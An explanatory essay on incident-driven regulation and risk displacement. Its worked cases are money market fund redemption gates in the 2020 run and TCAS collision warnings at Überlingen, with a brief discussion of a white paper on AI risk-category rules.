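# Rules written after specific incidents, and how they shape the next failure

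## How a disaster becomes a rule, and how a rule can move a risk

An incident-specific rule is a law, standard or industry requirement written to prevent a repeat of one event or one kind of event. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists nineteenth-century railway accidents, which led to mandatory safety equipment, and cholera epidemics, which led to public health regimes. In the twentieth century, London's "killer fogs" led to pollution controls, and the drug thalidomide helped bring in systems for approving drugs before they go on sale.

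Such a rule can reduce the harm that prompted it and still leave people facing a new one, either because the rule led to the new harm or because it did not cover a harm that would have happened anyway. The two cases look much alike in news coverage of a second disaster, but a rule that causes harm needs a different design, while a rule that covers too little may only need an addition.

### Why disasters produce rules

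The usual account in political science starts with attention. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda, John Kingdon described policy-making as three largely independent streams: problems that might get attention, proposals that could be attached to a problem, and current politics (who holds power, what interest groups want, the national mood). When the streams join, people who want change have a "window of opportunity". A disaster can open this window by drawing attention to one problem. Kingdon called this a focusing event, a term the political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined more tightly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policy makers and the public at almost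 the same moment. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

Once the window is open, advocates present the event as proof that existing policy failed and argue that their remedy would have prevented the disaster or reduced the damage. They have to hurry, because alarm fades as the costs of acting become clear, and their opponents benefit from delay. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, adds that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policy by themselves. The standard example is the 1989 spill from the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska, which ended a long stalemate in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

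Reforms adopted after a disaster were often proposed before it. Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, murdered many of his patients between 1974 and 1998. When this was discovered, blame fell quickly on the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors. Critics had complained for years that the council protected doctors too much, and extensive reforms had already been proposed. According to Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, in *Regulatory crisis*, reformers used the case to advance these proposals, even though the official inquiry, while very critical of the council, cleared it of blame. They conclude that a disaster's eventual effects on regulation can have only a loose connection to the original event. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a forum post on how societies might respond to an AI accident, similarly observes that policies that are ready and look easy are often the ones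 adopted when there is an opportunity for change. A proposal from an earlier dispute may be a good one, but it may also be poorly suited to the disaster.

Vivid events also change how likely people think a harm is. People tend to judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit reinforces itself once people start talking. Someone with little information about a chemical takes their neighbours' worry as evidence that it is dangerous. Someone else, who privately doubts it, keeps quiet or joins in to avoid disapproval. Each response makes the danger more prominent in public discussion and so more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials who understand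 the process try to start cascades that suit their aims. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, notes that an identifiable victim or villain helps, and that people in a safer society may find the same accident more scandalous.

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often force a debate on problems that have gone unresolved for years, though they think the regulatory response did harm in the cases they work through. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to a related part of Sunstein's work, arguing that views about risk also express cultural worldviews, which experts cannot simply correct with better numbers. Sunstein (2005) is more useful on displaced harm. In *Precautions against What?*, he argues that every precaution creates hazards of its own and that availability helps decide which hazards people see. After a disaster, people notice the widely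 reported original harm more readily than the remedy's side effects, which have not happened yet.

A disaster does not always lead to a rule. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, follows ten cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, where responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to new institutions and tighter standards. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) observe that the link between crises and regulation is so widely accepted that hardly anyone has tested it. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, and the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 came without a preceding crisis. Because the editors deliberately chose cases in which some change typically followed, the collection is evidence of how disasters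 lead to rules but cannot show how often they do.

### Four ways a rule can move harm

Doctors have long used the word "iatrogenic" for injuries caused by treatment. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites a study of more than 30,000 New York hospital records in which 3.7% of stays led to such an injury. Most people would see this as a reason for hospitals to count these injuries and try to reduce them, not as evidence that hospitals do more harm than good. Wiener wants regulators to take the same attitude to the side effects of their own rules.

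The main source for this way of thinking is *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by Graham and Wiener. They call the harm a rule is meant to reduce the target risk, and any harm the rule increases a countervailing risk. Their method, risk tradeoff analysis, is to find the countervailing risks, weigh them against the reduction in the target risk, and look for options that reduce both kinds of risk. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out their typology, which sorts cases by the kind of harm and who suffers it. A countervailing risk that reduces the original gain is a "risk offset", and a different risk in its place is a "risk substitution". The same kind of harm falling on other people is a "risk transfer", and a different harm falling on other people is a "risk transformation".

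Graham's chapter on American fuel economy standards shows how one rule can have several of these effects. Cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards apply only to new cars and raise their price, so people keep older, less efficient cars for longer. Manufacturers met the standards partly by building smaller cars, which in Graham's analysis put their occupants at greater risk of injury and death in crashes.

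For incident-specific rules, displacement is harm that a rule causes elsewhere. Graham and Wiener's types describe where the harm ends up. Redesigning a rule also requires knowing how the harm got there, and there are four main paths.

- Substitution is displacement in which people or firms switch to a means the rule does not name. If regulators ban the pesticide EDB, for instance, growers turn to alternatives which, as Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, reports, may be no safer and have had less study.
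- Anticipation is displacement in which people act early to avoid a rule's trigger and so bring on the harm. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied North Carolina landowners who could keep endangered woodpeckers off their land, and logging limits with them, by never letting their pines grow old.
- Interaction is displacement in which a required safeguard conflicts with another part of the system and creates a new fault. Early passenger airbags saved adults but could kill a child sitting in the front seat.
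- Diversion of attention is displacement in which checks and money follow the last failure and leave other risks with less. The Exxon Valdez spill aroused great passion while the burning of coal, with its well-documented harm to air quality, aroused much less.

The evidence for some of these examples is stronger than for others. The woodpecker case rests on records of real harvests, but Lueck and Michael (2004) found the effect in data from the 1980s and little sign of it in the 1990s, so anticipation can fade. Whether anticipation also drives investors out of money market funds that may restrict withdrawals is a separate empirical question. The coal example is the weakest because it shows only that public concern is uneven, not that anyone took inspectors or money away from air pollution to deal with oil spills. Diversion of attention is probably the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because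 the neglected risk leaves no evidence linking it to the rule.

A coverage gap is a later failure that falls outside a rule's wording but that the rule did not cause. A requirement for stronger tanker hulls does not prevent a blowout on a drilling platform, but nobody drills a well because tankers have become safer. Such gaps are common where a rule's duties apply only to harms it lists by name, such as bioweapons or sexual deepfakes. They may be good reasons to extend a rule, but counting them as displacement makes rules look more harmful than they are.

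Regulators miss displacement because, as Graham and Wiener point out, the new harm often falls on a scattered group with no voice in the decision, or lies outside the agency's legal mandate. An agency responsible for one risk also gets little reward for noticing another.

### Three questions and a worked example

Telling these possibilities apart in a real case takes three questions:

1. Did the rule answer an incident?
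2. Did the new harm come by a path that the rule opened?
3. What was the net effect, meaning the harm the rule prevented minus the harm it displaced, compared with having no rule?

The Shipman case shows why we should ask when a rule's content was settled. If it was settled years before the disaster, we can learn little from the rule's faults about the hazards of legislating in response to disasters.

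Judging whether a rule has moved a risk requires a comparison with a world without the rule, which is easy to get wrong. Critics of toxic waste clean-ups have pointed to the injuries that clean-up workers suffer. Wiener (1998) replies that those workers would have faced some danger in any other job, so only the difference in danger counts against the clean-up. Wiener adds that some claims of risk tradeoffs are no doubt exaggerated.

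An invented example shows a rule's net effect. Suppose that without the rule, 100 people a year suffer a certain harm, and another 10 suffer a related harm that the rule's wording doesn't cover. The rule prevents 80 of the 100 cases, but it also pushes some people towards other methods, which harm 30 people who would otherwise have been safe.

| Harms per year | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
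| The harm the rule targets | 100 | 20 |
| Related harm that happens anyway (coverage gap) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm that arises because of the rule (displacement) | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 60 |

The rule reduced the targeted harms by 80 but displaced 30 elsewhere, or 37.5% of the gain, so the net effect was 50 harms avoided. An official who looks only at the target will overstate the benefit by reporting 80. A critic who blames the rule for all 40 of the other harms will understate it, saying that half the gain has vanished and only 40 harms were avoided, because the critic treats the coverage gap as displacement. Displacement would have to exceed 80 before the rule did more harm than good.

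Airbags show the same pattern in real counts. Wiener (1998) gives US government figures for airbags since their introduction in the 1980s: on the driver's side they had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, and on the passenger's side they had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The displaced share was about 1.3% on the driver's side and nearly 20% on the passenger's side. Both airbags saved more people than they killed, but that hardly settles whether the passenger airbag was acceptable, because the people it killed were children. Regulators did not have to choose permanently between the people saved and the people killed. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) describes the solution, which was to put children in the back seat and fit airbags that adjust to the occupant.

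The same essay argues that side benefits should be counted too. A rule may prevent harms its drafters did not have in mind, much as Covid-19 shutdowns reduced air pollution. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will understate what a rule achieves.

When reducing one risk increases another, the increase can be smaller or larger than the reduction. In *Risk vs. Risk*, the chapter on eating fish finds that the cancer risk from toxic substances in the fish is in most circumstances tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease. The chapter on drinking water finds that a proposal to use less chlorine would probably cause enough waterborne disease to overwhelm the reduction in cancer.

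### The strong displacement thesis

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI governance, argues that regulation which sorts AI systems into risk categories tends to displace harm rather than eliminate it. In Paz's account, when a rule targets a specific application, sector or technical feature, the risk moves to unregulated domains, less visible actors or decentralised infrastructure, or shifts from technical failures to organisational ones. The paper is not specifically about rules written after disasters, but its argument should apply especially to them, since they tend to have narrower targets than a general scheme of risk categories.

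The reasoning depends on how firms adapt to a rule. Paz imagines a regulator that wants to prevent discrimination and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems used in hiring or credit. Firms respond by splitting each decision among several components (a filter, a recommendation model, a human reviewer), each of which falls below the high-risk threshold. The audits cover one component at a time, but the discrimination now arises from how the components combine, so every component passes and the discrimination continues in a form that is harder to detect. Smaller firms that cannot afford the compliance work leave the market.

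This is a scenario, and Paz offers no data for it. Paz writes that the pattern has been "repeatedly observed" but identifies no case. The paper's ten references are works on complex systems and on science and society, along with official AI rules and standards, and none of them measures displacement. Paz proposes treating each rule as provisional and monitoring its effect on the whole system, and does not conclude that regulation is futile.

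The mechanism is believable, and the landowners and their pines show that people do change what they do in response to a rule's trigger. But the scenario doesn't show how much harm is displaced. The same account of firms adapting would fit the invented example above whether the rule displaced 3 harms or 75. The claim that such rules mostly move harm would be true in that example only if the rule displaced more than 40 harms, half the number it prevented.

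Earlier writers on risk tradeoffs were more cautious. Whipple warned that regulation can merely transfer risk, but accepted that many, perhaps most, safety measures work without conspicuous shifts, and said that nobody knew how common the shifts were. Wiener (1998) thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than they had hurt, but admitted that this is difficult to test without good data or a clear idea of what would have happened without the regulation. These too are judgements rather than measurements. Paz's version is also hard to test because it predicts that displaced harm will turn up where nobody is monitoring. A fall in reported harm could therefore mean either that a rule works or that it has moved the harm to where it goes unreported, and someone has to count the harm outside the rule's target as well to tell which.

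## Finance: redemption limits on money market funds

Money market funds are a good place to look for anticipation, because US funds publish their liquidity every day and researchers can see which funds investors left, and when. A money market fund is a mutual fund that invests in high-quality short-term debt. Investors can withdraw their money on any day, so companies use the funds much like bank accounts, though the government doesn't insure them. Government funds hold almost only US government debt and loans secured by it. Prime funds also lend to banks and companies, and have usually paid a little more interest. In *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, put the total assets of money market funds at over $5.7 trillion in March 2023, including about $1 trillion in prime funds.

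### Why investors run on a fund

A prime fund promises cash on demand but owns debt that may take weeks or months to mature, and few people trade that debt even in normal times. If many investors leave at once, the fund uses up its cash and then has to sell other holdings at poor prices. The remaining investors bear the losses because those who left early were paid in full. An investor who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, even if the fund's assets are sound.

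A fixed share price made this worse. Until 2016, all US money market funds could sell and buy back their shares at $1, ignoring small changes in the value of their holdings. Someone who took out $1 when a share was worth 99.6 cents left the other investors to cover the difference. If the gap grew beyond half a cent, the fund might have to cut its price, which is known as "breaking the buck".

The Reserve Primary Fund, the oldest money market fund, held debt of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008. On 16 September the fund wrote off that debt, and its share price fell below $1. *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) describes how the run spread to other prime funds, from which investors withdrew more than $300 billion within a few days. Institutions left much faster than individuals, and government funds took in money. The run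 eased only after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set up emergency lending.

### The reforms of 2010 and 2014

The SEC responded in two stages. In 2010 it set the first liquidity minimums, which required prime funds to keep at least 10% of their assets in forms that turn into cash within a day ("daily liquid assets") and at least 30% in forms that do so within a week ("weekly liquid assets").

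The second set of rules, adopted in 2014, took effect in October 2016. Prime funds for institutions now had to let their share price float with the market value of their holdings. The rules also let the board of any prime fund restrict withdrawals once weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of the fund's total assets. The board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals or suspend them (known as a gate) for up to ten business days in any 90-day period. Every fund had to publish its daily and weekly liquid assets on its website each day.

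The SEC hoped that fees and gates would give panicking investors time to cool off and make those who left pay for the cash they used up. SEC commissioner Kara Stein warned that gates "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem" (quoted in Li, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). She added that a run on one fund could set off runs on others. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, and in the same year Cipriani and other economists published a formal model of the problem. The SEC adopted the gates six years after the run and over explicit objections, so the case doesn't fit well with the usual story of rules written in haste after a disaster.

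### How a gate gives investors a reason to leave early

Suppose a fund has $10 billion in assets, including $4 billion in weekly liquid assets. After bad news, investors start to withdraw. The manager pays them out of the liquid assets, because selling the rest would mean a loss.

| Withdrawn so far | Weekly liquid assets | Total assets | Liquid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 40% |
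| $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $9.5 billion | 37% |
| $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $9.0 billion | 33% |
| $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 31% |

At 31%, the fund could pay out almost a third of its remaining investors within a week without selling anything at a loss. But another $130 million of withdrawals, about 1.5% of the fund, would take it to the 30% threshold. The average institutional prime fund lost 2.7% of its assets a day at the height of the 2020 run, according to Li and colleagues, so one day of withdrawals at that rate would push this fund below the threshold. Investors can see the fund's percentage on its website, and they know the figure is a day or two old.

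Suppose a company treasurer has $100 million in the fund and needs it for wages. If she withdraws it today, she gets all of it and can move it to a government fund that pays slightly less interest. If she stays and the fund drops below 30%, the board may charge her up to $2 million to withdraw, which is more than a year's interest at the 1.8% such funds were earning in early 2020. The board may also block withdrawals for two weeks, leaving her unable to use the money for wages. Even if she thinks the board is unlikely to do either, leaving costs her almost nothing, and she knows the other investors can see this too. So investors leave when the fund is at 31% because it is close to the threshold, and their withdrawals push it below 30%.

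Without the rule, an investor might still worry that the fund was running short of cash. But she would have no reason to withdraw just before its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets, because nothing would change at that level.

The manager can stop the decline in liquid assets by selling longer-term debt instead, but in a crisis hardly anyone is buying it. The 2014 threshold therefore undermined the 2010 minimum, because funds that had built up a reserve for emergencies could not safely be seen using it. The main path here is anticipation, with some interaction between the two safeguards.

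### What happened in March 2020

Investors frightened by Covid-19 withdrew $96 billion, about 30% of the funds' assets, from institutional prime funds in the two weeks from 9 March. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced a facility that would lend to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds. Withdrawals stopped soon after the facility opened on 23 March.

No fund charged a fee or suspended withdrawals. Only one, the Northern Institutional Prime Obligations Portfolio, saw its weekly liquid assets fall below 30% of total assets, to about 27%. Investors kept leaving even though they could withdraw freely, and its managers decided in July to close it.

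Li and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board compared daily flows at institutional prime funds before and during the run. Before the run, a fund's weekly liquid assets made no difference to its flows. During the run, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9% of its assets each day, about a third of the average daily loss. The effect grew stronger as funds' liquid shares got closer to the 30% threshold. The asset manager BlackRock told its clients that fear of a fee or gate had turned the threshold into a new version of breaking the buck.

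Investors might also flee a fund with low weekly liquid assets because it is short of cash, whether or not it has a gate. Li and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. Investors worried about cash should care at least as much about daily liquid assets, but the fees and gates depended only on the weekly figure. Withdrawals followed the weekly figure, not the daily one. They also ran the same analysis on the 2008 run, when a similar share of money left but no fund had a liquidity-triggered fee or gate. In 2020, each percentage point less of weekly liquid assets was associated with about 0.14 percentage points more in daily outflows. In 2008, the increase was only 0.02 points, and outflows did not accelerate near the 30% level.

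The 2008 comparison is a bit rough, because the official measure did not exist then and the researchers had to estimate it from weekly data. A bigger limitation is that every US prime fund faced the same rule in 2020, so the study can show which funds lost more but not how much money would have left without gates.

*Preemptive Runs and the Offshore U.S. Dollar Money Market Funds Industry* (2021), a post by Cipriani and La Spada of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares two types of dollar prime funds based in the European Union. These funds buy assets similar to those of U.S. prime funds and sell almost entirely to institutions. European law let low-volatility funds impose fees and gates, but did not let variable funds do so.

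| Type of dollar prime fund | Share price | Fees and gates allowed? | Withdrawals in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institutional | Floating | Yes | Heavy |
| European low-volatility | Stable | Yes | Much the same as in US funds |
| European variable | Floating | No | About 20 percentage points lower than in US funds |

The daily gap between the variable funds and the US funds was 1.3 percentage points, and Cipriani and La Spada's longer paper finds a gap of the same size between the two European types. A stable price can't explain the pattern, since US funds had floating prices and did as badly as the low-volatility funds. A shortage of cash can't easily explain it either, because low-volatility funds had to hold more liquid assets than variable funds did. The remaining explanation is that calmer investors may have chosen the variable funds to begin with. Cipriani and La Spada found that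 differences in investor sophistication did not account for the result, but no such check can cover every difference between the investors in each type of fund.

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association, compared institutional prime funds with liquidity above and below 35% in *Experiences of US Money Market Funds During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020). Between 17 and 24 March, funds at or below 35% lost an average of 6.1% of their assets a day, and funds above it lost 3.3%. Retail prime funds, which only individuals can buy, showed no such gap. ICI had an interest in blaming the rule, and the same report disputes that withdrawals from prime funds caused or worsened the wider trouble in short-term markets. This comparison is also the weakest of the three. Only a handful of funds were below 35% on any day, and a fund that is losing money fast will drop below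 35% sooner, so some of the gap may reflect withdrawals reducing liquidity rather than low liquidity prompting withdrawals.

Still, ICI's members saw trading platforms often send investors automatic alerts when a fund's liquid assets fell below a level such as 35%. Some investors called to ask when funds were *required* to impose a fee or gate, although the rule only allowed it. The other data could not show these reactions. *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around* describes a later ICI survey, which found that a major reason for using the Federal Reserve's facility was to keep liquid assets well above 30%. Li and colleagues have better evidence for this from the facility's records. Funds whose liquid share had fallen furthest sold more to the facility, and the size of their withdrawals made no clear difference, so at least some of the public support went to protecting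 funds' liquidity ratios.

The main evidence on the other side comes from the Bank for International Settlements. *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* (2021) groups institutional prime funds by their minimum investment, as a rough guide to the size of their investors. Funds with large investors lost 1.7 percentage points more a day than those with smaller investors. Liquidity hardly affected these losses and made a difference only among funds with smaller institutions. This suggests that many large investors needed or wanted cash and would have left anyway. But the study sorts funds by their average liquidity in January and February, so it would miss a fund whose liquidity was comfortably above 30% at the start of March and close to 30% two weeks later.

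Individual investors did not watch the threshold, but Cipriani and La Spada found that they tended to leave retail funds whose sponsor also ran institutional funds, especially where institutions were leaving quickly. If gates drove out some institutions, they probably also drove out some individuals indirectly.

### How much of the run the rule caused

Some of the run would have happened without gates, as the 2008 run did, and in 2020 investors were also worried about a pandemic. The European comparison allows a rough estimate of how much gates contributed. If US institutional funds lost about 30% of their assets, and similar funds without gates lost about 20 percentage points less, then gates account for roughly two-thirds of the withdrawals, or around $60 billion. That estimate is probably high, because the two groups of investors may have differed and large investors were found to leave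 regardless of liquidity. A third would be easier to defend against sceptics, but nobody has established the actual share.

Prime funds were, however, in some ways safer in 2020 than in 2008. ICI calls them "substantially more liquid", which is true of the weakest funds but not of the average. In Li and colleagues' data, the average share of liquid assets before each run was about 41% in 2008 and 42% in 2020. The standard deviation fell from 23 percentage points to 5, so far fewer funds had almost no liquid assets, as one would expect from a minimum liquidity requirement.

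The run in March 2020 also involved less money than the one in September 2008. Prime funds' assets fell by $139 billion, compared with $386 billion in 2008, and the Federal Reserve's lending through its money fund facility peaked at $53 billion instead of $152 billion. This is mostly because prime funds held less money when the 2020 run began. Before the 2014 rules took effect, $740 billion had left institutional prime funds, and government funds grew by nearly as much as prime funds shrank. The two runs look similar in proportion. Both times, institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their money in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve's lending equaled nearly two-fifths of the fall in prime funds' assets.

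The net effect therefore depends on the rule. The gates very likely did more harm than good in the one crisis they faced, since no board used one and they seem to have added tens of billions of dollars to the run. The same can't be said of the 2010 minimums, or of the floating share price, which Li and colleagues found had no clear effect on withdrawals in 2020. People who cite March 2020 as proof that the reforms after 2008 backfired are generalising from one provision to the whole package.

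### The 2023 repair

Gates stayed in the rule until after a second run and a second rescue, which is one argument for reviewing financial rules on a fixed schedule. In 2023 the SEC acknowledged the "unintended effects" of the 30% threshold and removed gates, though a fund that is closing permanently can still suspend withdrawals. It raised the minimums to 25% for daily liquid assets and 50% for weekly liquid assets. It also removed the link between liquidity and fees so that managers could use their reserves without alarming investors.

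Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets. The fee covers the estimated cost of meeting those withdrawals by selling an equal proportion of each of the fund's holdings. The fund need not charge the fee if that cost is below 0.01% of the amount withdrawn, which the SEC expects to be common in normal markets. Boards can also charge a fee of up to 2% at other times.

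This trigger is harder to anticipate because whether withdrawals pass 5% on a given day depends on what all the other investors decide that day. Under the old rule, an investor who saw 31% on a fund's website could guess that the figure would soon fall to 30%, and could escape the fee by joining the rush to withdraw. Joining the rush now makes the fee more likely, and the investor pays it if it is charged.

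Some commenters on the SEC's plans feared that uncertainty about charges would lead investors to leave early, perhaps on a quiet day before the rush. The 2020 data partly support the SEC. In Li and colleagues' figures, an extra percentage point of outflow on one day predicted less than 0.2 of a point on the next, so yesterday's withdrawals are a poor guide to today's. But daily outflows can exceed 5% in a crisis. In ICI's sample, the funds near the old threshold lost more than that on an average day, while the others lost less. In a repeat of March 2020, some funds would charge the fee and others would not, and we don't know whether investors in the funds without a fee would wait to see if theirs was next.

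The industry had wanted the link to the 30% threshold removed, but it disliked the mandatory fee. In *Sold Under False Pretenses*, ICI calls the 5% trigger arbitrary and the fee hard to calculate. It also says the public never had a proper chance to comment on the details, because the SEC's original proposal mentioned mandatory fees only as a rejected alternative. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented, and Peirce asked whether one aim was to "kill prime funds".

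Many institutional prime funds closed. ICI counts 25 that were open to the public in June 2023 and nine in October 2024, when the fee took effect. Assets fell from $631 billion to $322 billion, including those in private funds, which asset managers mostly run for their own affiliates' cash. The SEC's *Money Market Funds Statistics* (2024) show that the public funds closed late, with 25 still reporting in June 2024 and only eight in October by the SEC's count. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR (2024)) attributes that year's withdrawals from prime funds mainly to sponsors closing funds or converting them to government funds before the rule took effect.

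Here too, sponsors acted early to avoid a rule's trigger, but they did not cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. They wound the funds down over months, and most of the money went to government funds, which are much less prone to runs. Investors do have less choice, and the banks and companies that used to borrow from prime funds may pay more to borrow. ICI documents the loss of choice but gives no figures for borrowing costs.

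The remaining institutional prime funds held about 66% of their assets in liquid form in December 2024, according to the SEC's *Money Market Funds Statistics* (2025), compared with a little over 40% before the 2020 run. That extra liquidity should help in a crisis whatever effect the fee has. ICI expects the fee's full effect to become clear only when a fund has to charge it.

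## Aviation software: collision warnings and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the money market case, the liquidity minimum and the withdrawal gate worked against each other, but that fault is hard to separate from investors' ordinary fear of a run. The interaction between safeguards is easier to study in airliner collision warnings, because flight recorders record, to the second, what each safeguard did and how each crew responded.

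### From Cerritos to a device on every airliner

On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 descending towards Los Angeles hit a small private plane over the suburb of Cerritos. The collision killed all 67 people in the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. The private plane had entered airspace where it needed a controller's permission, and nobody noticed in time. In 1987 Congress passed a law requiring airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft without relying on controllers.

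The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had been working on TCAS since 1981, so Cerritos mainly changed how soon airlines had to fit it. As with British medical regulation after Shipman, the disaster strengthened the push for a remedy that already existed. Congress set a deadline of December 1991. In 1988 people began to question whether introducing TCAS so quickly was safe, and a Senate subcommittee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to investigate. Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. Europe introduced its own requirement in January 2000.

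The remedy also only partly fit the accident. The private plane's transponder, a radio that answers radar signals, did not report its altitude. TCAS cannot issue an avoidance instruction without the other aircraft's altitude, so at best it would have warned the DC-9's crew to look outside. The FAA dealt with this separately by requiring altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports.

### How two aircraft get opposite instructions

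A TCAS unit sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. From the replies, it calculates each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, and estimates when it will be closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the thresholds for cruising altitude. At 48 seconds before the closest point, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, if the vertical gap will be too small, the unit issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction to climb or descend, never to turn.

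If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message requiring it to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher identification number switches. The software is also designed to keep the flight paths from crossing, so it normally instructs the lower aircraft to descend, even if that aircraft is only a few feet lower.

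The designers assumed that pilots would react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. That leaves about 30 seconds, in which an aircraft moves roughly 750 feet. For two aircraft that start at the same height, the possibilities look like this:

| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Vertical gap when they cross |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | About 1,500 feet |
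| Stays level | Descends, following TCAS | About 750 feet |
| Descends, following a controller | Stays level | About 750 feet |
| Descends, following a controller | Descends, following TCAS | About zero |

A controller can prevent a collision by moving one aircraft, and TCAS can also prevent it. But the aircraft may still collide if one crew follows the controller, the other follows TCAS, and both are told to climb or both to descend.

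### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, two planes were approaching each other at right angles over Lake Constance in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace.

Only one controller was working because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, and their work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus, and a fault in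 the backup phone system took up more of his attention.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins ordering a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
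| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew still descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. TCAS had directed the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev when the units set each aircraft's direction.

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller contradicted each other. A copilot sitting behind the captain pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew had received the controller's order first and had already begun to obey it, and then he repeated it more urgently. They did not take into account that a TCAS instruction to climb normally means the other aircraft has one to descend. No one in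 the Tupolev reacted when the Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" over the radio, perhaps because the message was hard to make out or the stress was too great.

Both units worked as designed. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed well above the Tupolev.

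Überlingen is displacement in the strict sense, because the two aircraft would not have collided that night without TCAS on the Boeing. The controller's mistake created the danger, but he then corrected it, and the required safeguard undid his correction. The Tupolev carried TCAS only because European airspace rules required it, as Russia did not require it on domestic flights.

### Two safeguards and no agreed order of priority

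This kind of interaction can happen only when two safeguards control the same thing, here an aircraft's height, and neither has access to the other's instructions. TCAS could not take account of the controller's order. The controller's screen did not show TCAS instructions because nobody had activated the automatic link that could have sent them to the ground, so he depended on a pilot telling him by radio. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the TCAS instruction came because his copilot had gone to the toilet. By the time the crew reported their descent 23 seconds later, the controller was listening to the Airbus.

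The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had written rules meant to keep controllers' instructions separate from those of TCAS. Controllers had to treat aircraft with TCAS the same way as aircraft without it. If a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller had to stop giving that aircraft instructions about its flight path, but the rules did not cover the seconds before the report arrived.

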